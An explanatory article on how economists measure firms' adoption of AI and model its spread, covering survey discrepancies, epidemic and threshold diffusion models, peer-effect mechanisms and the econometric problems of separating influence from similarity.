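# Peer and geographic effects on firms' adoption of AI and other digital technologies

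## What is firm adoption of AI, and how do economists model its spread?

A firm adopts artificial intelligence (AI) when it starts to use the technology in its work, for example to draft text, forecast demand or answer customers. Diffusion is the spread of that use among firms over time. Economists have studied the diffusion of new technologies since the 1950s, beginning with seed corn and industrial machinery, and much of this research is about whether firms decide independently. A peer effect occurs when other firms' adoption changes a firm's own. Such effects could arise because firms learn from each other, compete with each other, hire each other's workers or gain more from a technology that their trading partners also use. Many of these contacts are local, so peer effects might help explain why adoption clusters in certain regions, though regions also differ in their industries, firm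 sizes and skills.

Researchers must decide which firms count as adopters before they can measure how firms influence each other. For AI, the choice of definition changes the measured adoption rate by tens of percentage points.

### Trying AI, relying on it and building it

A firm where one manager has opened a chatbot twice and an insurer that has rebuilt its claims handling around a model can both truthfully say they use AI. The joint firm survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission therefore asks how much firms use it. *Innovation without borders*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports the answers for twelve EU countries: 30% of firms did not use AI, 32% used it very infrequently, 29% moderately and 9% significantly. The adoption rate is therefore 70% if any use counts, 38% if use must be at least moderate, and 9% if it must be significant. About 28% of the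 firms had invested in AI by June 2025, ranging from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, so many must have been using AI without investing in it, presumably through free or cheap tools.

Other evidence also points to wide but shallow use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. But the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of US adopters used AI in three business functions or fewer.

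Using AI also differs from developing it. A law firm that subscribes to a chatbot is a user, a company that trains models for sale is a developer, and a bank whose engineers build their own fraud detector is both. Researchers who count job adverts for machine-learning engineers will find the bank and miss the law firm, while those who use data on AI subscription payments may do the reverse. Peer effects found in one group need not hold for the other, because developers compete for scarce specialists and subscribers mostly do not.

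### How much the measure matters

Two official surveys gave very different rates of AI use among Italian firms in 2025. The national statistics office, Istat, found that 16.4% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI (Reuters, *Italian firms using AI double in a year but still small minority*, 2025). The Bank of Italy, which surveys firms with at least 20 employees, found about 27%. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025), which uses the Bank of Italy's data, contrasts the 27% with an EU survey figure of 8.2%, which it dates to 2025. The 8.2% is actually the figure for 2024, as ANSA's *13.5% of EU companies use AI, up 5.5%* (2025) confirms. This error makes the gap look nearly twice as wide as it was.

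Firm size explains part of the remaining eleven points. Istat's rate exceeds 50% among companies with more than 250 employees, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, usage among enterprises doubles*, so a survey that leaves out the smallest firms will tend to find higher adoption. The Bank of Italy also counted use in any form, and many of the adopters it counted were still experimenting.

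The gap is even wider in Finland. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, put adoption there at 37.8% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The ECB's survey put it above 80%, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*.

The wording of a survey question can affect measured adoption as much as the sample does. Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then changed the question from use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any of its business functions", and the rate rose to between 17% and 18%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that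 the change raised measured adoption by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, perhaps because manufacturers had been using AI more in the office than on the production line.

Adoption rates also depend on whether surveys count firms, jobs or people. Allen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, compares three US surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right, because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but provide 56.2% of the jobs. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, adoption would be 0.9% by firm and 56.2% by employment.

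Allen thinks that differences in samples and units explain most of the variation. Weighting explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* applies employment weights to the Census Bureau's own responses and gets 32%. Allen suggests some possible reasons for the remaining 46 points. The 78% comes from a survey of senior executives, who may know more about their firms than the Census Bureau's respondents, about a tenth of whom answered that they did not know. The executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI. The Census Bureau's respondents may also take its question to mean substantial use.

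Payment records avoid the problems of self-reporting but introduce selection bias. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. The exact figure, 55.9%, covers only businesses whose transactions the payments company Ramp can see, as Benaich explains in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). A business counts as an adopter if it made even one payment for AI that month.

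### Adoption at the end of 2026

Adoption is rising fast on every measure. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of Census Bureau figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of US employer businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau then changed its question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order, and the share was 25.0% at the start of November. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that just before that change, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine and 23.3% of those with one to four.

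The average share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025 (data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal). Some countries report much higher figures for 2026. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least 10 employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). In Finland, the share rose 17 points in one year to 55% (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). Latvia's share is lower, at 18.5%, up 6.3 points (Latvia's statistics office, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026).

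German firms may not be well ahead of American ones, because the two surveys measure adoption differently. The German survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but this probably explains little of the gap, since only 22.1% of US firms with 10 to 19 employees report using AI. The Census Bureau asks about AI use within a two-week window, so a firm that uses AI once a month will often answer no. This may explain more of the gap.

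### The S-curve and the epidemic model

Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957) gave economists their standard picture of diffusion. Hybrid seed raised yields, but farmers had to buy new seed every year and breeders had to develop varieties to suit each area. Griliches plotted the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each US state and repeatedly found the same S-shaped curve, in which adoption started slowly, rose steeply and then levelled off. He described each curve by its starting date, slope and ceiling. He attributed the starting dates to seed companies entering the most profitable markets first, and the slopes and ceilings largely to how much farmers stood to gain.

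In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Edwin Mansfield studied how large firms in coal, steel, brewing and the railways imitated each other in adopting twelve innovations. He argued that a firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as the share of firms using it grows, because their experience makes it less risky and their competition makes delay more costly. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and less expensive. On average, it took 7.8 years for half the firms to adopt.

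The epidemic model reduces this idea to one line. Suppose that K firms will eventually use a technology, that N of them already do, and that firms learn about it from users. Each non-adopter has b informative contacts a year, and a fraction N/K of these are with adopters. There are K − N non-adopters, so the number of new adopters per year is

dN/dt = bN(K − N)/K

Epidemiologists use the same equation for a simple infection. Take 1,000 firms, ten initial adopters and b = 1. At the outset firms adopt at a rate of 1 × 10 × 990/1,000, or about 10 a year, because there are few users to learn from. The rate peaks at 250 a year when half the firms have adopted. By the time 900 have, it has dropped to 90, because hardly anyone remains to be persuaded. Solving the equation gives N = 1,000/(1 + 99e^(−t)), where t is the time in years:

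| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 27 | 69 | 169 | 355 | 600 | 803 | 917 | 968 | 988 |
| New that year | – | 17 | 42 | 100 | 186 | 245 | 203 | 114 | 51 | 20 |

In this model, the S-shape depends on firms learning from each other. If they all learned from a supplier's advertising instead, adoption would be fastest at the start, when the most firms had yet to hear of the technology, and would slow from then on. However, an S-curve in real data is not necessarily a sign of contagion.

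### The rank model and the same curve without influence

In the rank model, also known as the threshold model, every firm knows about the technology from the start and none is influenced by the others. Firms differ in how much they would gain from the technology, and each adopts it as soon as its gain exceeds the cost. As the cost falls, the few firms with exceptional gains adopt first, then the many with moderate gains, and finally the few with little use for it. Paul David used this reasoning in 1966 to explain the spread of the mechanical reaper. A reaper paid for itself only on a large enough farm, and the necessary size shrank as harvest labour became more expensive relative to the machine.

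With suitable numbers, the rank model reproduces the table above exactly. Suppose the yearly gains of 1,000 firms follow a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with a mean of €60,000 and a scale of €10,000 (a standard deviation of about €18,000). The technology costs €105,950 a year in year 0, and this cost falls by €10,000 each year. In year 3 it costs €75,950, and the 169 firms that would gain more than that have adopted it. By year 5 the cost has fallen to €55,950 and 600 firms have adopted the technology. By year 8 the cost is €25,950 and the total is 968.

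In general, the share of firms whose gain exceeds a cost c is 1/(1 + e^((c − m)/s)), where m is the average gain and s is the scale of the distribution. If the cost falls by v a year, this share follows the epidemic model's curve, with v/s in place of b. An economist who fits the curve and obtains b = 1 may have measured how often firms learn from each other, or how fast the cost fell relative to the differences between firms. Because both models produce the same curve, fitting it doesn't provide evidence of peer effects.

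The two models predict different effects from an intervention. Suppose a government pays ten more firms to adopt at the outset. In the epidemic model, 291 firms have adopted by year 3 instead of 169, because each adopter informs other firms. In the rank model, the subsidy adds at most ten adopters, and none in the long run if those firms would have adopted later anyway.

Diffusion curves are also hard to fit to AI because firms began adopting it recently and nobody knows what share eventually will. If all US firms eventually adopt AI, fitting the epidemic equation to the Census Bureau's 17.3% and 24.6% gives a b of about 0.5, with half of firms using AI around the end of 2028. If only half of firms ever have a use for it, b is about 0.7. The Bureau also changed its survey's wording in November 2025, so a curve fitted across that date would show the effect of the new wording as a burst of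 adoption.

The evidence on hybrid corn fits both explanations, even though its adoption curves are complete. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities for a 1943 study. The farmers recalled that salesmen had usually brought the first news of the seed, but that neighbours had done the most to persuade them. Griliches, however, accounted for much of the variation between states with profits alone. To choose between such explanations, researchers need to know the order in which firms adopted. Even that is not enough, because in the rank model, neighbouring firms with similar gains would also adopt at about the same time. This is one form of what economists call the reflection problem, the difficulty of telling whether a group influences its members or only reflects their behaviour.

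## Why would one firm's adoption make another's more likely?

Learning, shared workers and suppliers, compatibility and competition could each make one firm's adoption depend on another's, but they would produce different patterns of adoption. A firm that learns from its neighbours should respond when nearby firms adopt, while a firm that needs compatible software should respond when its main customer adopts, however far away that customer is.

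Much of the relevant theory was written to explain why firms cluster in cities. Duranton and Puga (2003), in *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, note that economists usually name three reasons, which go back to Alfred Marshall in 1890: knowledge spillovers, a shared labour market and shared suppliers. These theories can explain the spread of AI only if firms benefit from their neighbours' use of AI, not merely from having neighbours.

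### Learning what works

If an accountancy firm is thinking of buying an AI tool to sort its clients' invoices and a nearby firm already uses it, the accountants might hear that the tool saves time, or that it misreads handwritten receipts. This is a knowledge spillover, meaning useful knowledge that a firm gets without fully paying for it.

Suppose the accountants think there is a 40% chance that the tool would pay for itself, and will buy it once they are 50% confident. If worthwhile tools satisfy 80% of their users and poor tools satisfy 40%, one satisfied neighbour raises their confidence to 57%, or (0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4), and they buy. A disappointed neighbour would have lowered it to 18%. Learning from others can therefore slow adoption as well as speed it up.

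Richard Jensen showed in 1982 that a firm in this position should wait to adopt until its confidence passes a certain level. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) explains that if information is free, firms following this rule eventually adopt any profitable technology, because enough observations reveal its true value. But a run of misleadingly good reports can also lead a firm to adopt an unprofitable one.

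It is less clear how far such knowledge spreads. Practical tips may pass mainly between people who meet, while anyone can read a published case study. Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, judged that economists had good models of sharing and matching in cities but did not understand learning there deeply enough.

### Shared workers and suppliers

An insurer that wants to build its own claims model needs machine-learning engineers. They may hesitate to move to a city where only one company would employ them, since they would have to leave if the project failed. If a bank and a hospital in the city also employ such engineers, the risk is smaller. Marshall called this advantage "a constant market for skill".

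Paul Krugman turned Marshall's idea into a model, which Duranton and Puga set out. Firms have good and bad years at different times and adjust their hiring accordingly. A firm that dominates its labour market pushes up wages whenever it expands. With more firms, one firm's good year partly offsets another's bad year, so wages depend less on any single firm. For n firms, this adds the following to each firm's expected profit:

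(n − 1)/n × σ²/(2γ)

Here σ² is the variance of the shocks to each firm's productivity, and γ measures how quickly extra workers become less productive. The factor (n − 1)/n is 0 for a lone firm, 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. If this model applies to AI engineers, early adopters should help each other much more than later ones do. However, the calculation holds the number of workers per firm constant. If the number of adopters grows faster than the number of engineers, wages rise and each new adopter may discourage the next.

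Firms can share suppliers as well as workers. A furniture factory that wants cameras to detect flaws needs a company to install and maintain them. If that company has fixed costs of €400,000 a year, it needs €40,000 from each client when it has ten local clients, but only €20,000 when it has twenty. A larger market can also support more specialised suppliers. In Duranton and Puga's model, doubling an industry's workforce more than doubles its output because producers can draw on a wider range of suppliers.

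Some facilities can't be built on a small scale. Duranton and Puga give the example of an ice rink, which 1,000 people can share but which can't be replaced by 1,000 rinks a thousandth of the size. Firms may be able to share a laboratory for testing industrial robots in the same way, at least until it becomes crowded. But a firm that subscribes to a chatbot shares the provider's computers with customers around the world, so the need to share facilities gives it little reason to follow its neighbours.

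### Compatibility and competitive pressure

A technology has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more of that user's partners adopt it. Katz and Shapiro (1994), in *Systems Competition and Network Effects*, discuss markets in which people use compatible components together, which makes popular products inherently more valuable. For example, a food wholesaler's AI agent that places and negotiates orders is useless while all the suppliers take orders by telephone, but it gains value with each supplier that installs a compatible system. Network effects can also be indirect, as when a system's popularity attracts developers who write add-ons for it.

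This mechanism should be strong for card payments, since a shop gains nothing from a terminal until its customers carry cards. It should be weak for an AI tool that drafts emails, because the recipients don't need AI to read them. If standards compete, a partner's choice of one may even deter a firm from adopting another.

Competitors can influence a firm's decision to adopt even if it learns nothing from them. Suppose two parcel carriers each earn €100,000 a year on a route. If only one adopts AI route planning, it undercuts its rival and earns €150,000, while the rival's profit falls to €50,000. If both adopt, each earns €110,000. Before paying for the technology, a carrier therefore gains €50,000 by adopting alone, but €60,000 by adopting after its rival has. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that a firm gains more from adopting when others adopt.

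If the technology costs €55,000 a year, neither carrier will adopt it alone, but each will if the other does. Each would then be left with €55,000 instead of the original €100,000. Firms that fear falling behind can thus adopt a technology that makes every firm in the market worse off, though their customers may benefit from lower prices.

### A threshold model with peers

The rank model needs only one more term to include all these mechanisms. Let g be a firm's private gain from a technology, c its cost and p the share of the firm's peers that have adopted. The firm adopts if

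g + βp > c

where β is the extra gain from adopting when all peers have adopted rather than none. If β is zero, this is the rank model again.

Suppose the private gains of 1,000 firms are spread evenly between zero and €100,000 a year, and β is €30,000. At a cost of €100,000, no firm adopts. If the cost falls to €90,000, the 100 firms with private gains above €90,000 adopt. Adoption is now 10%, which makes the technology worth €3,000 more to every other firm, so another 30 adopt. Those 30 lead nine more to adopt, and so on. The reaction slope, s, is 0.3, because a rise of one percentage point in peers' adoption increases a firm's chance of adopting by 0.3 points.

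The total increase in adoption, T, consists of the direct effect of the lower cost, d, and the response to other firms' adoption, sT. Solving T = d + sT gives

T = d/(1 − s)

Economists call 1/(1 − s) the social multiplier. It is 1.4 for a slope of 0.3 and 3.3 for a slope of 0.7, which would require a β of €70,000 in this example. The table shows the percentage of firms that have adopted after each round of responses:

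| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peer effect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| s = 0.3 | 10 | 13 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| s = 0.7 | 10 | 17 | 21.9 | 25.3 | 27.7 | 33.3 |

Stronger peer effects also take longer to reach their full size. With a slope of 0.7, a researcher who stopped measuring after two rounds would see only about half of the eventual increase.

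In *The Social Multiplier*, Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002) derive the same formula for large groups and point out that multipliers tend to be large only if the slope is at least 0.33. The formula also requires people to respond to each other's actions. If they respond only to each other's fixed characteristics, there are no further rounds and the multiplier is 1 + s. For instance, a firm might find AI easier to adopt because its neighbours employ many engineers, whether or not those neighbours use AI. Paying the neighbours to adopt AI would then not make the firm more likely to adopt it.

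When the slope is close to 1, a small error in it changes the multiplier a lot, from 6.7 for a slope of 0.85 to 10 for 0.9. Estimates from real firms may also measure something slightly different from the slope. Baumann and colleagues' figure of 0.57, for example, relates the share of investment that a firm plans to spend on AI to the share of its peers that invest in AI, so it can't simply replace s in the formula.

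### When adoption tips

If the slope is above 1, each round of adoption is larger than the one before, and the formula no longer applies. Adoption keeps growing until it reaches firms that respond less. This can produce two stable outcomes for the same firms, technology and cost.

The rank model's bell-shaped distribution of gains, with a mean of €60,000 and a scale of €10,000, can illustrate this. If β is €60,000 and the cost is €90,000 a year, the reaction slope is 1.5 when half of firms have adopted, because many firms are close to indifferent, but well below 1 when very few or nearly all have. If 40% of firms use the technology, the peer term is worth €24,000, so only the 35% of firms with private gains above €66,000 want to use it. As some users give it up, the technology becomes less attractive to the rest, and adoption drops to 29%, then 23%, and eventually settles at 7%. If 60% use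 it at the outset, adoption instead rises to 65%, then 71%, and eventually settles at 93%.

Two regions with identical firms could therefore end up with adoption rates of 7% and 93% because one had a better start. A temporary subsidy that raised adoption from 7% to just over 50% would have a permanent effect.

A gradual fall in cost could also cause a sudden jump in adoption. As the cost dropped from €90,000 to about €85,850, adoption would rise gradually from 7% to 21%, and any further fall would take it to about 96%. If the cost then returned to €90,000, adoption would decline only to 93%. A researcher who saw the jump might look for a large event that caused it and find none.

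Baumann and colleagues exclude such tipping from their model of AI investment, in which each firm invests a weighted average of the return it expects and the investment it expects from others. To ensure a single outcome, they keep the weight on others below 1 and add a condition on how firms interpret signals. Excluding tipping may be reasonable for tools that a firm can use alone. Tipping is more plausible for a technology that needs partners, since β could make up most of its value.

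### Rivalry and waiting

Competition can also make followers less likely to adopt. Suppose instead that the parcel carrier without AI has loyal customers and still earns €80,000 after its rival adopts. It would gain only €30,000 by following, compared with the €50,000 that its rival gained by adopting alone. If adoption costs €40,000, one carrier adopts and the other doesn't. The second carrier has still lost profit to its rival, but its incentive to adopt depends on how much of that loss it could recover by adopting.

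In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) studied two firms that each choose when to adopt. Adopting early takes profits from the rival, while waiting may reduce the cost. A companion article, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum 1981), showed that if the value of adopting falls as more firms adopt, identical firms with perfect information will adopt one after another, even if there are infinitely many of them. Gradual diffusion is therefore compatible with a negative, positive or zero peer effect. In the threshold model, business stealing reduces β and can make it negative. With a slope of −0.3, the multiplier is 1/1.3, which shrinks a ten-point increase in adoption to 7.7 points.

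The threat of business stealing can nevertheless hasten the first adoption. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that if firms can quickly see and respond to each other's moves, each tries to adopt just before its rival. This brings the first adoption forward until leading is worth no more than following. Hoppe cites a study by Genesove of US daily newspapers in the 1960s that fits this theory. In markets where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset presses. A firm may therefore hurry to adopt while it expects a rival to do so, and lose interest once the rival has adopted. Researchers could then find a positive peer effect in surveys about expected adoption even where records of past adoption show a negative one.

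Knowledge spillovers also give firms a reason to wait. If the first clinic to buy an AI diagnostic tool will reveal whether it works, each clinic would prefer another to take the risk. In Mariotti's 1992 model of this situation, there is some chance that no firm ever adopts. In Hoppe's own model, two rival firms race to adopt a technology that is likely to succeed, but wait for each other if success is unlikely. A slightly lower chance of success can leave both firms better off, because it ends a wasteful race.

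*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models AI deployment under safety risk. In the model, first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially if their technologies are closely correlated. But firms may also delay to benefit from rivals' experiments, so that too few enter.

Long delays in adoption are hard to explain. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949. Hoppe reports that no major US steel producer adopted it until 1964, and that its share of US capacity then rose from 12% in 1968 to 80% by 1980. Steelmakers might have been waiting for each other's results or, as the economist Ulrich Doraszelski has argued, for better furnaces.

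Theory alone doesn't determine whether the positive or negative effects are larger. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) found that technology spillovers from research and development (R&D) among US firms outweighed the effects of rivalry, making the social return to R&D at least twice the private return. The balance could differ for AI adoption, since a firm that buys a standard tool probably creates less new knowledge for others than one that runs a laboratory.

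### Predictions to test

The mechanisms imply different patterns of influence:

| Mechanism | Distance | Type of link | Type of technology | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge spillovers | Stronger nearby if people share know-how in person | Contact with users, including former colleagues | New and hard to judge without trying | Works even for a monopolist, though close rivals may hide their results |
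| Specialised labour | Mostly within commuting distance | Employers of the same occupations, in any industry | Built or adapted in-house | Needs several employers, but they need not compete for customers |
| Shared suppliers and infrastructure | As far as the supplier can serve | Customers of the same supplier | Needs installation, maintenance or local facilities | Depends on the number of customers more than on rivalry |
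| Compatibility | Follows trade, even over long distances | Customers, suppliers and others that exchange data | Works only with partners' systems | A dominant partner can impose its standard |
| Competitive pressure | As far as the product market extends | Rivals for the same customers | Lets adopters take many customers from non-adopters | Absent under monopoly, stronger with close rivals |
| Business stealing (negative) | As far as the product market extends | Rivals for the same customers | Worth less to each firm as more rivals adopt | Absent under monopoly |
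| Waiting (negative) | As far as firms can observe results | Other potential adopters | Uncertain and costly to reverse | Needs others to watch, so a duopolist may wait where a monopolist would adopt |

Some of these predictions overlap. Know-how, labour or local suppliers could each explain influence that fades with distance. Baumann and colleagues face a similar problem in comparing domestic with foreign peers. Their model predicts a stronger response to domestic firms through both learning, because domestic firms' experience is more relevant, and competition, because they are closer rivals. A monopolist offers a cleaner test, since it has no rivals to fall behind but can still learn from firms in other markets.

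## How can influence between firms be told apart from similarity?

Firms in the same town, industry or supply chain often adopt a technology at about the same time. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, made a similar observation about people in groups generally. The firms may be influencing each other, but similar firms also tend to end up in the same places and supply chains, which economists call sorting. A correlated shock, such as a broadband upgrade, can also lead neighbouring firms to adopt together even if none of them pays attention to the others.

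Sorting affects supply chains as well as places. A carmaker that needs digital quality records will choose suppliers that already keep them. Its suppliers will then use more software than other firms, even if the carmaker never persuaded any of them to install it.

### Two towns without any influence

Suppose that a university town and a seaside resort have 1,000 firms each. In both towns, 60% of software firms and 10% of restaurants use AI, and no firm cares what the others do. Only the mix of industries differs:

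| | University town | Seaside resort |
|---|---|---|
| Software firms | 800, of which 480 use AI | 200, of which 120 use AI |
| Restaurants | 200, of which 20 use AI | 800, of which 80 use AI |
| Adoption rate of the town | 50% | 20% |

A researcher who ignores industry might regress each firm's adoption on the share of other firms in its town that use AI. The slope is 0.99, even though the true effect is zero. Read as causal, that slope would mean that a ten-point rise in neighbours' adoption makes a firm 9.9 points more likely to adopt, and it would imply a social multiplier of over 100.

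Comparing only firms in the same industry reduces the slope to about zero. But this works only because industry is the one relevant difference and is recorded in the data. Suppose instead that software firms near the university have more technical staff, so that 70% of them use AI, compared with 50% in the resort. The towns' overall adoption rates are then 58% and 18%. Comparing only software firms still gives a slope of about 0.5, because their adoption rates differ by 20 percentage points while the towns' overall rates differ by 40.

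Following the same firms over several years removes the effect of permanent differences like these, but not the effect of correlated shocks, which hit many firms at once. If a software supplier opens an office in the resort and signs up 100 new customers, adoption in the town rises by ten percentage points at the same time as each of them adopts. The customers seem to be following each other, although they are all responding to the same salespeople.

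### Manski's reflection problem

Even if researchers have recorded every relevant trait and ruled out shocks, they may still be unable to tell whether a group influences a firm or the firm influences the group. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which one causes the other. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), Manski found that researchers can't infer influence from a group's average behaviour unless they already know who belongs to each reference group, meaning the group to which its members respond. If a bank watches other banks across Europe, researchers who study its neighbours will look for influence in the wrong place.

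Knowing the groups may still not be enough. Suppose that a firm's chance of adopting AI, A, is

A = u + sp + qE + re

Here p is the share of firms in the town that use AI, e is the percentage of the firm's own staff who are engineers, and E is the average of e in the town. The reaction slope, s, measures the response to neighbours' adoption. The response to neighbours' engineers, whether or not those neighbours use AI, is q, while r is the effect of the firm's own engineers and u is a constant. Averaging over all firms in the town gives p = u + sp + (q + r)E, and therefore

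p = (u + (q + r)E)/(1 − s)

The town's adoption rate depends only on its average share of engineers, so the researcher can't observe a change in one while the other stays fixed. Substituting this expression for p into the first equation shows what the data do reveal, which is the combined effect of E:

(q + sr)/(1 − s)

Suppose r is 0.5. If firms copy their neighbours' adoption with a slope of 0.5 and ignore their neighbours' engineers, the combined effect is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The combined effect is also 0.5 if firms ignore their neighbours' adoption but benefit from their neighbours' engineers with a q of 0.5. With suitable constants, the two cases produce identical data. Yet a subsidy that directly led 100 firms to adopt would eventually produce about 200 adopters in the first case and only 100 in the second.

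If sorting and shocks play no part, the combined effect shows that neighbours affect a firm's adoption in some way. Knowing this may be enough for a firm choosing where to locate, but not for a government deciding whether to subsidise adoption.

Cohen-Cole (2004) argued that the reflection problem applies to a special case, and that researchers can solve it when agents respond to more than one reference group. For instance, a law firm might respond both to other law firms and to other businesses in its town. Because these groups only partly overlap, their adoption rates need not move together.

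### Lags, instruments and partners of partners

Researchers often relate a firm's adoption this year to its peers' adoption last year, since this year's decision can't have caused last year's. But they must also assume that whatever led the peers to adopt last year isn't leading the firm to adopt now.

The two towns show how this can fail. Suppose that AI becomes cheaper and adoption rises from 60% to 75% among software firms and from 10% to 15% among restaurants, in both towns. In the university town, 130 of the 500 firms without AI adopt it, or 26%. In the resort, 70 of 800 do, or 9%. Firms with more adopters around them last year are three times as likely to adopt this year, even though no firm has influenced another. The rates differ because the university town had more software firms that had not yet adopted AI.

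An instrument changes peers' adoption and affects the firm only through that change. For example, a government might offer AI grants to manufacturers, but not service firms, in some towns. If the grants raise manufacturers' adoption by 20 percentage points, and service firms' adoption rises by four points more than in other towns, the estimated response is 4/20, or 0.2. This estimate is wrong if the grants also pay for a training centre that service firms can use. It is unreliable if the grants barely affect manufacturers' adoption. If they raised it by only one point, a chance difference of half a point among service firms would produce an estimate of 0.5.

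Networks can also provide instruments. Suppose a bakery buys only from a mill, and the mill also buys from a farm that has no direct contact with the bakery. The farm wins a free trial of an AI system, which makes the mill 12 percentage points more likely to adopt AI and the bakery 3.6 points more likely. The bakery's reaction slope is 3.6/12, or 0.3, because the farm can affect the bakery only through the mill. This holds whether the mill responded to the farm's adoption or to something else about the farm.

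This method requires an accurate map of who deals with whom, such as one drawn from records of sales between firms. If the map omits a friendship between the baker and the farmer, the researcher attributes the farmer's direct influence to the mill. The method can also mislead when firms choose partners like themselves, since a bakery that likes new technology may choose a mill that chooses farms that like it too. The method fails in a group whose members all influence each other equally, because every partner of a partner is also a direct partner.

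### Events and expected exposure

Other researchers use the timing of adoption. In a staggered event study, they might follow suppliers whose main customers adopt AI in different years and see whether the suppliers' adoption speeds up afterwards. If the adoption rate had been rising by three percentage points a year among all suppliers, and rises by eight among those whose customers have just adopted AI, the estimated effect is five percentage points.

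The researcher must assume that without the customers' adoption, adoption in both groups of suppliers would have kept rising by three points a year. Similar trends before the customers adopted make this more plausible but can't prove it, because a shock might hit a customer and its suppliers in the same year. Suppliers may also adopt before their customer does. If a supermarket announces in 2026 that it will order through AI agents from 2027, and its suppliers adopt in 2026, the researcher may see no effect or wrongly conclude that the suppliers influenced the supermarket.

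The estimated effect also depends on which firms are used for comparison. A standard regression partly compares suppliers whose customers have just adopted with suppliers whose customers adopted years earlier. If influence takes several years to build up, adoption in the earlier group is still accelerating, and the regression subtracts that acceleration from the estimated effect. Newer methods use only suppliers whose customers have not yet adopted for comparison. This comparison is still poor if those suppliers learn from the affected ones, because influence then raises adoption in both groups.

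Another problem is that firms with more partners are more likely to have at least one that has adopted AI. If one firm in ten adopts at random, a firm with one partner has a 10% chance of being linked to an adopter, while a firm with ten partners has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). Firms with more partners are usually larger, and large firms adopt AI more often anyway. Comparing firms with and without an adopting partner would therefore partly compare large firms with small ones, even if chance decided which partners adopted.

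Kirill Borusyak and Peter Hull published a general correction for this in 2023. The researcher simulates the random draw many times, calculates each firm's expected exposure to adopters given its place in the network, and adjusts for it. A firm with ten partners then counts as unusually exposed only if more of them adopted than expected by chance. This requires knowing how the draw happened, which is easy if a lottery awarded the grants but much harder if firms chose when to adopt.

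### Randomised information and technology

Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by running experiments. Several recent ones told randomly chosen firms how many of their competitors use AI. Because the choice was random, any later difference between the plans of informed and uninformed firms should come from the information, apart from sampling error. But these experiments measure how firms respond to a belief about competitors, not how much they would learn from visiting a neighbour or hiring its staff. Executives may also never carry out the plans they report.

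The other way is to give a technology to randomly chosen firms and see whether it spreads to the others. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, did this among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Most firms cut pentagons from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. The researchers invented a die that packed the pentagons more tightly, raising the number per sheet from about 250 to 272. It lowered total costs by about 1%, a useful saving in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The typical firm could recover the cost of adopting it in 43 days.

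In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms, cash worth $300 to 18, and nothing to 79. They expected the first group to adopt quickly and had chosen its size to detect spillovers to the others. They could track adoption unusually well because all six diemakers in the city reported their sales. They counted a firm as an adopter only once it had made more than 1,000 balls with the new die.

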